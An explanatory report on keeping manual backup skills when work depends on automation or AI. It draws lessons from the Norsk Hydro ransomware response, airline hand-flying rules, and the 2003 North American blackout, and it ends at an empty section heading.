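# Manual Backup for AI-Dependent Work: What Aviation, Power Grids, Hospitals and Navigation Can Teach

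## What a manual backup is and when it is needed

A manual backup is the people, methods and practice that an organisation keeps so that work can continue when an automated system is unavailable or wrong. Pilots, grid operators, hospital staff and ships' navigators all have some form of one. Whether to keep one is a newer question in analysis, diagnosis, writing and coding, where people now hand much of the work to artificial intelligence (AI).

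At about 10:45 p.m. on 18 March 2019, an operator at an aluminium plant in Magnor, Norway, found a ransom note on a computer screen. The note came from LockerGoga, malicious software that was encrypting files across the network of the plant's owner, Norsk Hydro, one of the world's largest aluminium producers. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a manager decided at about 3 a.m. to shut down more than 23,000 PCs and 3,000 servers, and employees did so by unplugging power and network cables one by one.

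The company then switched to paper. Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* recounts that staff pulled order documents from binders, some plants switched to manual procedures, and retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that staff at one plant phoned customers and asked them to text their orders or send them to personal email accounts. They set up old computers from storage to print the orders and bought nearly all the printers, paper and cartridges at a Staples shop. The salespeople had no working computers either, so they put on safety gear and carried the printed orders to the workers on the floor.

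Idaho National Laboratory says all 35,000 Norsk Hydro employees worked manually for three weeks to a month, but the company's own figures show uneven results across its businesses. Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019) reported that three days after the attack, the extrusion business, which turns ingots into components for carmakers and builders, was at half its capacity, while the smelters kept running, partly under manual operation. A week later, Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) reported normal production in energy and alumina, and normal production with more manual operation in smelting and rolling. Most extrusion units were at 80 to 85 percent, but the unit making building systems was at 40 to 50 percent, up from 20. These figures are only a rough measure of how well the manual backup worked, because they do not separate its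 contribution from that of restored systems. The attack cost about $71 million, and some parts of the business took over a year to recover fully.

Running a plant at half its output on printed orders is a degraded mode, a defined way of working with less capability or at lower volume when people lose the normal system. Hydro's use of paper runners only partly met this definition, because the staff invented some of the method that week.

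How much a degraded mode can deliver depends on unaided performance, meaning how well people do a task without the automated or AI help they normally use. Unaided performance can be poor for two reasons. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to form a skill because AI did the work through which the person would have learned it. The distinction comes from recent writing on medical training, in which *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) adds a third failure, mis-skilling, where a learner acquires a flawed skill that looks sound.

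A deskilled worker needs a refresher, but a never-skilled worker needs to be trained from the start, which takes longer and requires somebody who can still teach the skill. Hydro could call on its retirees because they had once worked the old way, while a new employee who had only ever taken orders from a screen would have had no such experience to draw on.

### The four parts of a working backup

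Any working backup has four parts: a signal that the system has failed, a defined fallback mode, people able to work in that mode, and practice that maintains their skills. A backup can fail if any one of these is missing. Paper forms are no use to staff who have never filled one in, and a well-drilled team won't act if nobody knows that the system has failed.

Hydro had an unmistakable signal, because the ransom note appeared on the screen. It had part of a manual mode in its paper documents and its emergency organisation at corporate, business-area and plant level, which a company spokesman told Microsoft had worked to its benefit. It also had people who could work manually, some of them retired. The case is least reassuring on practice, because the retirees' skill was left over from an earlier way of working. A company cannot count on finding such people, since fewer remember the old system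 each year.

*Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and three other federal bodies, recommends that operators of critical infrastructure practise running their equipment by hand and routinely test their continuity plans and standby systems. (Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment such as pumps and breakers.) In May 2026 CISA went further with an initiative called CI Fortify. According to the American Hospital Association (2026), organisations should under this initiative be ready to disconnect from outside networks during a geopolitical conflict, and should practise replacing systems or switching to manual ones in case that isolation fails.

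This advice is about physical equipment, which people usually operated manually before computers. Later sections cover whether AI-dependent work has the same four parts.

### Bainbridge's argument

Practice is the hardest part of a manual backup to keep. The classic explanation comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), whose *Ironies of Automation* discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argues that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not working.

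Taking over an automated process requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level quickly and smoothly with few adjustments. A novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, so the output swings around the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automated process may have become a novice again. He may set the process swinging himself and then struggle to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from his own corrections.

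It also requires knowledge, and Bainbridge thought this problem worse. People recall what they use often. They learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results, and they do not retain classroom teaching without such exercises. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, which later generations could not be expected to have. Decades later, writers on AI called this problem never-skilling.

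Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must take over suddenly lacks this knowledge and has to act on minimal information.

When an automatic system fails, something is usually wrong with the process itself, and it needs unusual handling. The operator who takes over should therefore be more skilled and less busy than average. Instead, he has lost skill through lack of practice under automation, and the emergency has made him busier.

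Bainbridge doubted that watching an automated process keeps the operator's mind on it. Vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person, using more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

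The premises of her five-page paper are not equally well supported. Experiments support the half-hour limit and the contrast between experienced and inexperienced operators. She gives no measurement for her claim that skill fades with disuse, and the point about later generations is a worry she passes on. She also did not think that every process needs a manual backup. She wrote that a plant should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers cannot build a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Practised humans are needed for the processes between these cases, which people must stabilise and cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight.

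For those she proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, an idea also found in airlines' hand-flying policies, or practice on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but only a faithful one can teach fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training for emergencies has to teach general strategies. Her last irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they hardly ever need a person and so their operators miss the practice that frequent alarms provide.

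That conclusion is uncomfortable for a manager who bought the system to save labour. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) examined case studies from three technology-dependent fields to identify where the ironies persist. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and office work often gives them more time than a control room does. An analyst who loses her software may have days to find another way to do the work. A sudden takeover is therefore less of a problem for her than for a plant operator, but the slow loss of knowledge is just as serious.

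### The four stages of a task

The skills a person stops practising depend on which part of the task the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages and gives designers a framework for deciding which to automate, and how far. An ordinary car journey has an example of each stage.

- **Gathering information.** A reversing camera shows the driver what is behind the car.
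- **Analysing it.** A navigation app combines distance and traffic into an expected arrival time.
- **Deciding.** The app picks one route out of several.
- **Acting.** Cruise control works the accelerator.

They separated the stages because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A driver with a reversing camera still judges the gap and turns the wheel, so she keeps practising both. A driver who lets an app choose every route for five years still handles the car well but may no longer know the way across town.

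The attack on Hydro mostly affected the outer stages. The company lost the systems that carried orders to the factory floor, which it could replace with paper and people on foot, and some of the systems that controlled machines, whose work people could do by hand. Nobody had to work out what customers wanted, because the orders specified it. AI tends to be used in the middle stages, analysis and decision. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written jointly by agencies from seven countries, lists typical uses that include spotting early signs of equipment trouble, predicting when a machine will need maintenance and recommending decisions to operators. Paper cannot do this work, so the backup is a person who can still analyse and decide.

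### Three occasions for a backup

A manual backup is most obviously needed when the system stops because of a power cut, a cyberattack or an outage at an AI provider. Everyone notices this kind of failure at once. The need for a backup then depends on how much of the work cannot wait and how long the outage lasts. A team that loses its writing assistant for an afternoon can usually postpone the work, but Hydro had furnaces running and customers waiting, and its interruption lasted weeks.

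The second occasion for a manual backup is when the system keeps running but gives wrong or missing output without any sign of a fault. In such a silent failure, even a good backup goes unused because nobody knows it is needed. Older automation had this problem too. Bainbridge warned that a controller can hide a developing problem by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. Her rule was that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A written summary that omits a crucial contract clause breaks that rule because it reads as smoothly as a complete one.

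The defence here is verification capacity, people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automated checker. An organisation could have this ability without being able to do the whole job by hand, or the reverse. CISA and its partners discuss both under the name "AI dependency". They say operators may miss critical safety information if the AI misses it, and may lose the skills for running equipment manually or without AI. Tsim and colleagues relay a hospital case that is closer to office work. A second-year resident produced an AI-written note with flawless structure and detail, but struggled to explain its reasoning when asked. That doctor would have been badly placed to notice if the note had been wrong.

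Finally, an organisation can lose a system permanently because the supplier discontinues it, a regulator bans it, or its price rises beyond what the organisation can afford. There is often notice, which leaves time to retrain. But because the system will not return, a manual backup that delivers half the normal volume, tolerable for three weeks, becomes permanent unless the organisation finds another system or enough trained people. Occasional drills are poor preparation for this. Written methods and a few people who can teach them would be more useful.

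The case for keeping old skills is also most open to challenge when the loss is permanent. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that printing put scribes and copyists out of work, and publishers today don't employ scribes in case the presses stop. But the article also cites a study in which doctors who routinely used AI in colonoscopies found fewer precancerous lesions once they worked without it. In the same article, Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, proposes that society should fix a short list of "non-negotiable" skills, and his examples are verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. These general abilities would help on all three occasions, but they would not have enabled anyone at Hydro to run an extrusion press by hand. Whether a narrower skill of that kind is worth maintaining depends on how likely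 the loss is, how long retraining would take, and what would happen to customers or patients in the meantime.

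## How pilots keep the ability to fly by hand

Airline pilots must be able to fly the plane to a runway by hand if its automatic systems fail, but they get little everyday practice. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, estimates that crews use automation for 90 percent of flight time, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016). Airlines and regulators try to preserve the skill through hand-flying on ordinary flights, simulator tests and minimum requirements for recent experience. They also teach crews to take over from the automation in stages.

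### Stepping down through the levels

Three systems do most of the automatic flying. The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold or change its heading and height. The auto-throttle adjusts engine power to hold a speed. The flight director only displays a cue showing how far to raise the nose or bank the wings, which the pilot can follow by hand. A flight management computer stores the planned route and sends it to the other systems.

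The Office of Inspector General described four levels at which crews use this equipment.

| Level | Autopilot | Auto-throttle | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-flight | On | On | Programs the route beforehand and monitors |
| Tactical auto-flight | On | On | Sets each change of heading, speed or height on a control panel |
| Manual | Off | On | Flies by hand, following the flight director; mostly for takeoff, initial departure and landing |
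| Full manual | Off | Off | Flies by hand without a flight director, for instance to avoid another aircraft |

The crew must understand at all times what the automation is doing. If they lose that understanding, they reduce the automation step by step, or disconnect it altogether, and fly by hand until they know what is going on. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by eye doctors and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, describes this as one of pilots' "golden rules".

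Suppose an aircraft starts turning the wrong way because someone typed a wrong point into the route. The crew can select the correct heading on the control panel, which makes the autopilot stop following the stored route. If the aircraft still does not respond correctly, they can disconnect the autopilot and turn the aircraft by hand. Each step leaves fewer systems that could be causing the problem, and the crew can wait until the aircraft is safe to look for the error. The method increases their workload, and it works only if they can fly competently at the lower level of automation.

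Real cockpits don't fit the four levels neatly. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular for airlines, the FAA points out that crews can switch the autopilot, auto-throttle and flight director on and off independently. A pilot may have the autopilot on and the auto-throttle off, which none of the four levels covers. The FAA therefore advises airlines not to define rigid levels between "everything on" and "everything off", and to teach crews which combination suits which situation. So stepping down often means switching off the component the crew no longer trust.

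Two pilots also have to agree on who is flying. One is the pilot flying, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who checks the aircraft's path and must be ready to intervene. To swap roles, the first pilot says "You have the flight controls", the second replies "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats the opening phrase and looks to confirm the exchange. The FAA recommends this procedure because accident investigators have found cases in which both pilots were flying and nobody was monitoring. It considers taking over easier than giving up control, because the pilot who intervenes has already decided to act, while the other may be startled and still trying to work out why.

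### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447 as it crossed the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot and auto-throttle disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that the crew had not recognised the stall. The co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height.

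Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, killing some passengers. According to Ong and colleagues, the pilots were relying on the auto-throttle to hold their speed and did not realise that they had set up the automation wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. According to the Office of Inspector General, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determined that the crew did not properly understand the automation, let the speed drop through poor monitoring and failed to break off the landing correctly.

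The two crews lacked different parts of a working backup. The Air France pilots got a signal when the autopilot disconnected, but they could not work in the mode it left them in. The Asiana pilots got no such signal. For them this was close to a silent failure, although the equipment was working as designed. Stepping down would have helped only if they had noticed that they no longer understood their aircraft, and they did not.

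Monitoring is therefore as important to the backup as handling. In a 1994 study cited by the Office of Inspector General, the NTSB found monitoring errors in 31 of the 37 US airline accidents it reviewed. The office's own auditors read 19 airline plans for initial simulator training, and only five specifically mentioned monitoring. The FAA quotes a 2015 report by the International Air Transport Association, an airline trade body, in which pilots had failed to notice 44 percent of a sample of their own data-entry errors in the flight management computer. The FAA wants crews to learn quick checks for gross errors, because such systems are usually right but sometimes wrong. This trains verification capacity, and a pilot could be good at it and still handle the aircraft poorly.

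### Hand-flying on ordinary flights

Current US policy on hand-flying goes back to *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert the FAA sent to airlines six months before the Asiana crash. An analysis of flight data had shown an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA said automatic systems had improved safety, but warned that using them continuously could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly when something went wrong. It encouraged airlines to let crews fly by hand on ordinary flights when workload was low.

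Later that year the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which included regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers, reported on accidents, incidents and normal flights worldwide. It found weaknesses in how pilots recovered from stalls, took over from automatic control and retained their manual skills. It also found that pilots often deal with hazards before they cause harm, and that the aviation system is designed to rely on this. The group recommended setting standards for manual flying, giving pilots opportunities to practise and testing their skills directly.

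Neither document required airlines to change anything. The Office of Inspector General reported in 2016 that the FAA was "not well positioned to determine" how often airline pilots flew by hand, and that it had not established whether its 2013 alert had led to more hand-flying. After visiting nine airlines, the office expected pilots to have fewer chances to fly by hand, because the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on precise automatic navigation. Airlines also require crews to use the autopilot above 29,000 feet, where controllers may separate aircraft vertically by 1,000 feet instead of 2,000.

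The FAA's next alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), was more specific about what airlines should allow. It recommended that pilots occasionally hand-fly the whole departure and arrival, and possibly an entire flight where conditions and rules permit, and that they practise with different equipment switched off. The captain should decide case by case, weighing weather, time of day, traffic, fatigue, the crew's experience and the aircraft's condition. Airlines should avoid blanket rules such as a ban on hand-flying at night.

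The FAA also advised against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence". A quota would have been easier to audit than a captain's judgment, but no one had shown that ten hours was the right number. A pilot short of hours at the end of the month might also disconnect the autopilot in conditions where she would otherwise have left it on. The FAA did not state this second concern, but it fits the agency's emphasis on judgment.

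The FAA's 2022 circular repeated this advice and added that airline policies requiring too much automation may erode manual skill. Long flights carry extra pilots so that each can rest, which leaves each pilot with fewer hours at the controls and few landings, so the FAA asked airlines to guarantee these pilots regular turns in a control seat. It also recommended that airlines check their policies against test results, pilot surveys and recorded flight data. All of this advice is not legally binding. The FAA still lists the circular as active, and none of the draft circulars open for comment on its *Flight Standards Service* page in late 2026 concerned manual flying.

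European regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised its own bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), in June 2025, and it is also non-binding. Some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage crews to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. EASA noted that the FAA's circular allowed for extensive hand-flying on normal flights, and said airlines should first assess carefully under what conditions pilots can practise with passengers on board. It asked them to use recorded flight data to check whether hand-flying makes flights less precise, and to adjust their policies accordingly.

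The disagreement is about where pilots should practise. A pilot who hand-flies a routine arrival practises in real traffic and weather, but she flies somewhat less precisely and has less attention left for everything else. EASA considers the risk of the practice itself and suggests that airlines measure it. The FAA leaves more of that judgement to the captain on the day.

### Simulators and the 90-day rule

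A simulator avoids the hazard and lets instructors present failures that no airline would stage with passengers aboard. EU rules require 48 hours of simulator training every three years, according to Ong and colleagues, and other jurisdictions set their own amounts. In the United States, the FAA published a new training rule in November 2013, which became mandatory in 2019. It added manual exercises that include slow flight, recovery from stalls, extreme attitudes and bounced landings, and flying without reliable airspeed readings, which is the situation the Air France crew faced.

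A test is only informative if pilots can't prepare for every detail. The FAA acknowledged that many required hand-flown exercises are well known and repetitive, so passing them may be weak evidence of a pilot's skill in other situations. It suggested adding scenarios pilots do not expect, such as hand-flying a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, auto-throttle or guidance from air traffic control.

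The FAA also objected to tests that stop too early. An examiner who watches a pilot fly only the last few miles, with the aircraft already set up to land, learns whether she can hold it steady, but not whether she can plan the descent, manage speed and height together, talk to controllers and handle a late change of instructions. For a fault in the trim system, which holds the nose at a set angle, the FAA wanted the exercise to run from the first sign of trouble to the landing. Stopping once the pilot has steadied the aircraft would leave most of the problem untested.

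Between tests, American airline pilots must also meet a practice floor, a minimum amount of recent unaided work needed to stay qualified. Under section 121.439 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a pilot may serve on an airline flight only if they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the preceding 90 days (Gan and Gan, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, 2026). Reactor operators must meet a much heavier requirement, counted in shifts.

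The 90-day rule is easy to check, but it ensures only a little practice. Pilots normally fly takeoffs and landings by hand anyway, and after takeoff they can usually engage the autopilot at 500 feet, or lower where the FAA approves it. Three takeoffs and landings may therefore involve only a few minutes of hand-flying in three months, nearly all of it in the part of the flight that the FAA considered too narrow for a test. The rule stops pilots from landing with passengers after a long absence, but it does not maintain the skills that the Air France crew needed at high altitude.

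Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills in an Automated Cockpit Environment*, found no requirement for pilots to practise manual flying regularly between yearly proficiency checks. He argues that the hand-flown parts of these checks are short and sit inside longer scenarios, so a pilot can pass after a year with almost no sustained practice. Leonidov, who works for the airline VietJet Air, proposes his own training programme as a remedy.

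### Hands and head

If three landings every 90 days are too few, pilots need to know what to practise and how often. Researchers have some evidence on what to practise but much less on how often.

In a 2014 NASA study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested which flying skills pilots retain. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation, and graded their performance. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control held up well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, struggling to keep track of their position and diagnose faults promptly when the navigation displays were off.

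A 1976 review, which Leonidov summarises, found a similar pattern. After a break from flying, pilots generally kept well-learned control skills, but within a few months they became markedly worse at recalling procedures, doing calculations and keeping their bearings.

Casner's team tested a small group of sixteen pilots. Each was tested at only one point in their career, so the study cannot show how fast skills fade over years of automated flying. It does show which abilities were weak in working pilots with valid licences.

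Two other studies are less reassuring about manual flying skills. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a precision approach by hand, following radio beams that mark the direction and slope of the descent to the runway. They compared short-haul with long-haul pilots, and captains with first officers, and found that long-haul pilots strayed further from the beams than short-haul pilots. As Gan and Gan report, recent practice predicted performance better than total flight experience or the time since flight school.

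An experienced captain can thus be less accurate than a junior colleague who lands several times a week. This is probably the most useful result in the aviation literature for any organisation that plans to rely on its senior staff in an emergency. However, although the researchers chose the pilots at random, nobody assigned them at random to long-haul or short-haul flying. The two groups may differ in age, career path and the size of aircraft they usually fly, which could explain some of the gap. Ebbatson's result is also a correlation. To isolate the effect of practice, an airline would have to give similar pilots different amounts of it and test them afterwards.

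The findings on manual control are compatible if the studies measured different degrees of skill. Casner's team judged whether pilots could still fly acceptably, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed from an exact path. A pilot can lose some precision and remain safe, but losing track of the aircraft's position or failing to recognise that an instrument is wrong is more dangerous. The FAA says accident and incident reports show a pattern of manual-flying errors in abnormal situations that stem from weak cognitive skills.

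Pilots scored worse in a separate test by the Flight Safety Foundation in 2010. The Office of Inspector General reported that they averaged 3.2 on takeoffs and 2.4 on holding patterns, the loops aircraft fly while waiting to land, on a five-point scale where they needed a 4 to meet FAA standards. A holding pattern demands more planning than a takeoff, and crews usually leave it to the computer. The Foundation attributed the scores partly to a decline in manual skill. That is plausible, but a single round of testing cannot show how much the pilots' skill had declined.

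A pilot who disconnects the autopilot and follows the flight director's cue practises controlling the aircraft by hand, but the equipment has already calculated where the aircraft should go. To practise working that out herself, which is the skill that fades, she also has to switch off the flight director and navigate from the basic instruments. Both FAA documents list that combination among those that airlines should let pilots use. An hourly quota would count both kinds of practice equally.

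### Evidence that the policies work

Organisations outside aviation could copy three parts of this arrangement: a certain amount of recent unaided work, a test of performance without the usual aids, and a defined way to reduce automation when people lose track of what the system is doing. Ong and colleagues already propose minimum unaided practice for doctors. The three parts depend on one another, because pilots who practise without being tested may be practising the wrong thing, and reducing automation is dangerous for a crew that has neither practised nor been tested.

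Nobody knows whether the policies have reduced accidents. To show that they have, researchers would need to establish three things. The first is that the FAA's encouragement led pilots to fly by hand more often, which the 2016 audit found the FAA had not measured. The second is that the extra flying improved their skill, which the studies of recent practice make likely. The third is that the added skill prevented crashes. This is the hardest to test, because accidents are rare, each has several causes, and aircraft, procedures and training have all improved over the same years.

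Leonidov comes closest to estimating how much the loss of flying skills contributes to accidents. He collected 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which airliners went out of control in flight. In 41 of them, or 56 percent, investigators cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. That supports the view that such skills matter when things go wrong. But his category combines handling with awareness, and the fact that investigators cited these factors does not show that more practice would have saved the flight. Leonidov writes that the precise effect of skill loss on accident rates is difficult to isolate.

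Even a good policy would be hard to confirm from accident records. Leonidov's sources cover about 450 million flight hours, with roughly one loss-of-control case for every six million. At that rate, an airline flying a million hours a year would expect one case every six years, and could go a decade without one even under a bad policy. The PARC/CAST group said such low accident rates make it "very challenging" to justify the cost of further safety measures. Small deviations from the intended path are far more common, and airlines already record them. Some European airlines forbid most hand-flying and others encourage it, so regulators could compare how accurately the two groups' pilots fly when they have to take over, after allowing for differences in routes and aircraft. This would test whether airlines that encourage hand-flying have more capable pilots, but not how many accidents the practice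 prevents.

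## How control-room operators prepare to lose their tools

Grid operators work far from the power lines they manage and know the state of the grid only from what their computers show them. If those computers fail, the operators lose information and analysis, whereas a pilot whose autopilot fails has to take the controls. This makes grid operators the closest older parallel to people who lose an AI system.

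### What the software does

Supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment, and each line can carry only so much power before it overheats and sags. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which investigated the North American blackout of August 2003, the grid must also be able to withstand the loss of any one line or generator, and after such a loss operators have 30 minutes to make it ready for the next. Engineers call this basic requirement the N-1 rule. Operators comply by changing how much each power station produces, rerouting power or, as a last resort, disconnecting some customers, which they call shedding load.

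They rely on a set of programs called an energy management system, which has four main parts.

| Part | What it does | What operators can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection (SCADA) | Gathers readings from substations and power stations, and sends commands to switches | Phone other control rooms for readings and send staff to substations |
| Alarms | Sound or flash when a switch changes position or a reading passes a limit | Search screen after screen for changes, over and over |
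| State estimator | Fits the readings to a mathematical model to estimate voltages and flows across the grid | Work from the raw readings |
| Contingency analysis | Calculates what would overload if a particular line or generator failed | Rely on studies made earlier, and leave a larger safety margin |

If the alarm system fails, a person can do its job slowly, because the readings are still on the screens. Contingency analysis is harder to replace. The Task Force checked the Ohio grid of August 2003 against more than 800 possible failures, and nobody could do that by hand every few minutes. Operators who lose this tool can still run the grid, but they no longer know which failures would be dangerous.

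### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Shortly after 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software stalled in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. New readings went unprocessed, and no further alarms reached the operators. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring companies. The operators could have found the same data by searching their screens, but they did not know they needed to. Engineers can set up an alarm system to give a warning when it fails, but FirstEnergy's had no such warning.

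The automatic backup made things worse. At 2:41 p.m. the server running the alarms failed, and a standby server took over its programs, including the stalled alarm program. The standby failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds now took up to 59 seconds. Pens on the paper charts kept drawing straight lines at the last valid reading, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. Each server failure automatically paged the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 3:08 p.m. and believed they had solved the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working, and the alarms were still frozen.

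The Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region and should have provided a second check, was also having trouble with its tools. Around midday its state estimator began to give bad results. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes and fixed the fault, but forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 2:40 p.m., but the program failed again because its model still included a line that had gone out of service. MISO's tools were not fully working again until 4:04 p.m.

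Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of FirstEnergy's main lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. None was carrying more than its emergency limit, and the first was at only 44 percent. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, so even operators who had learned of the first failure immediately would have had slightly less than the 30 minutes the N-1 rule allowed.

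People outside the control room saw that something was wrong and phoned. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility that owned part of the third line, called at 2:32 p.m. to say that the line had briefly switched off and on again. FirstEnergy's staff had no record of it. AEP called again at 3:19, and the operator replied that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. His reply persuaded AEP's staff, who a minute later dismissed their own correct reading as a "fluke".

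The calls became more urgent. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes at about 3:35 and again at 3:42. He called a third time at 3:46 to say the plant was close to shutting down, and warned, "you're going to have a bigger problem". FirstEnergy's operators had begun to suspect a fault, but thought it was on somebody else's system. At 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the alarms failed, one of them told the IT staff that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating.

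Only a full restart would have cleared the alarm fault. FirstEnergy's staff decided against it because the grid was by then precarious and a restart would have left them with even fewer tools until it finished. The Task Force calculated that the company could have averted the wider blackout by disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, over a fifth of the area's load, before another major line failed at 4:06 p.m. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for this and did not attempt it by hand. The outage spread across eight US states and into Canada and left 50 million people without power, according to *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003).

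This was a silent failure. If the screen had gone blank, the operators would have turned to the telephones. Because it looked normal, they relied on it to judge the phone calls, when they should have checked the screen against what callers were telling them.

It is easy to judge the operators too harshly, because investigators reading the transcripts knew which calls mattered and the operators did not. Some callers were also wrong. At 3:45 a tree-trimming crew reported a fault but named the wrong line, one the operator could see was still carrying power.

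Software was only part of the cause. After a large generating unit shut down at 1:31 p.m., FirstEnergy's staff did not check what the next failure would do, although their alarms were then still working. The Task Force found that the company's contingency analysis program was probably running all afternoon but that nobody consulted it. Operators sat in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs and had no systematic briefing at shift changes, so they rarely shared the clues they had. They had never practised on a simulator or received formal preparation for emergencies. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the industry's reliability organisation, rejected the explanation that "the alarm processor failed" and blamed the decisions and omissions of the people and organisations involved.

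### Backup control centres

In 2003 the industry's reliability guidelines were voluntary. The blackout investigators made 46 recommendations, the first of which was mandatory rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. In 2006 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator, certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to develop and enforce such rules. NERC's standards use the codes EOP for emergency operations and PER for personnel. FERC approved the current rules on control centres and restoration in *Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018) and still listed both among its approved standards in a 2025 filing.

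NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (EOP-008) requires grid companies to have a plan for moving to backup facilities within two hours of losing a control centre. The backup must provide monitoring, control, logging and alarms. The plan must name who decides on the move and whom to notify, and explain how staff will manage the risk until the backup is running. Both sites must keep a copy. Once a year, each company must test the plan by timing the move and running on the backup for at least two continuous hours.

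The backup here is a second set of tools, so operators who switch to it still have help. This is reasonable for analysis that people cannot do by hand, and an organisation that depends on one AI supplier could do the same by keeping access to another. But the second set helps only if it does not fail together with the first. NERC requires that neither site depend on the other, a condition that FirstEnergy's two servers probably would not have met, since the stalled program transferred from one to the other. NERC does not require the sites to use different software, so two independent sites could still share a bug.

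The annual test also begins with a simulated loss of the main control centre, which staff can plan for. FirstEnergy's operators would have needed practice at working out from a few odd phone calls that their tools had failed, an earlier step that EOP-008 does not test.

### Training the operators

NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, or PER-005, sets the training requirements for the people who run the grid. It requires each company to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability, review the list every year and train its operators on those tasks. The company must verify at least once that each operator can do each assigned task, and again within six months if the task changes. Companies that manage parts of the grid where problems from exceeding limits could spread to other areas must also provide emergency training on a simulator or similar technology. A companion standard, PER-006,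 requires power-station staff to learn how the protective equipment that can disconnect their generators works.

The simulator requirement addresses a gap that the 2003 investigators identified, but PER-005 does not specify how many hours or how often. The "at least once" check is weaker still. Unlike the airline pilots' 90-day rule, it need not recur, so a grid operator who passes it never has to retake it under this requirement unless the task changes. Companies may well do more, since they must evaluate their training programmes every year, but the standard leaves the amount of practice to them, much as the FAA leaves hand-flying to airlines and captains.

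### Restarting a dead grid

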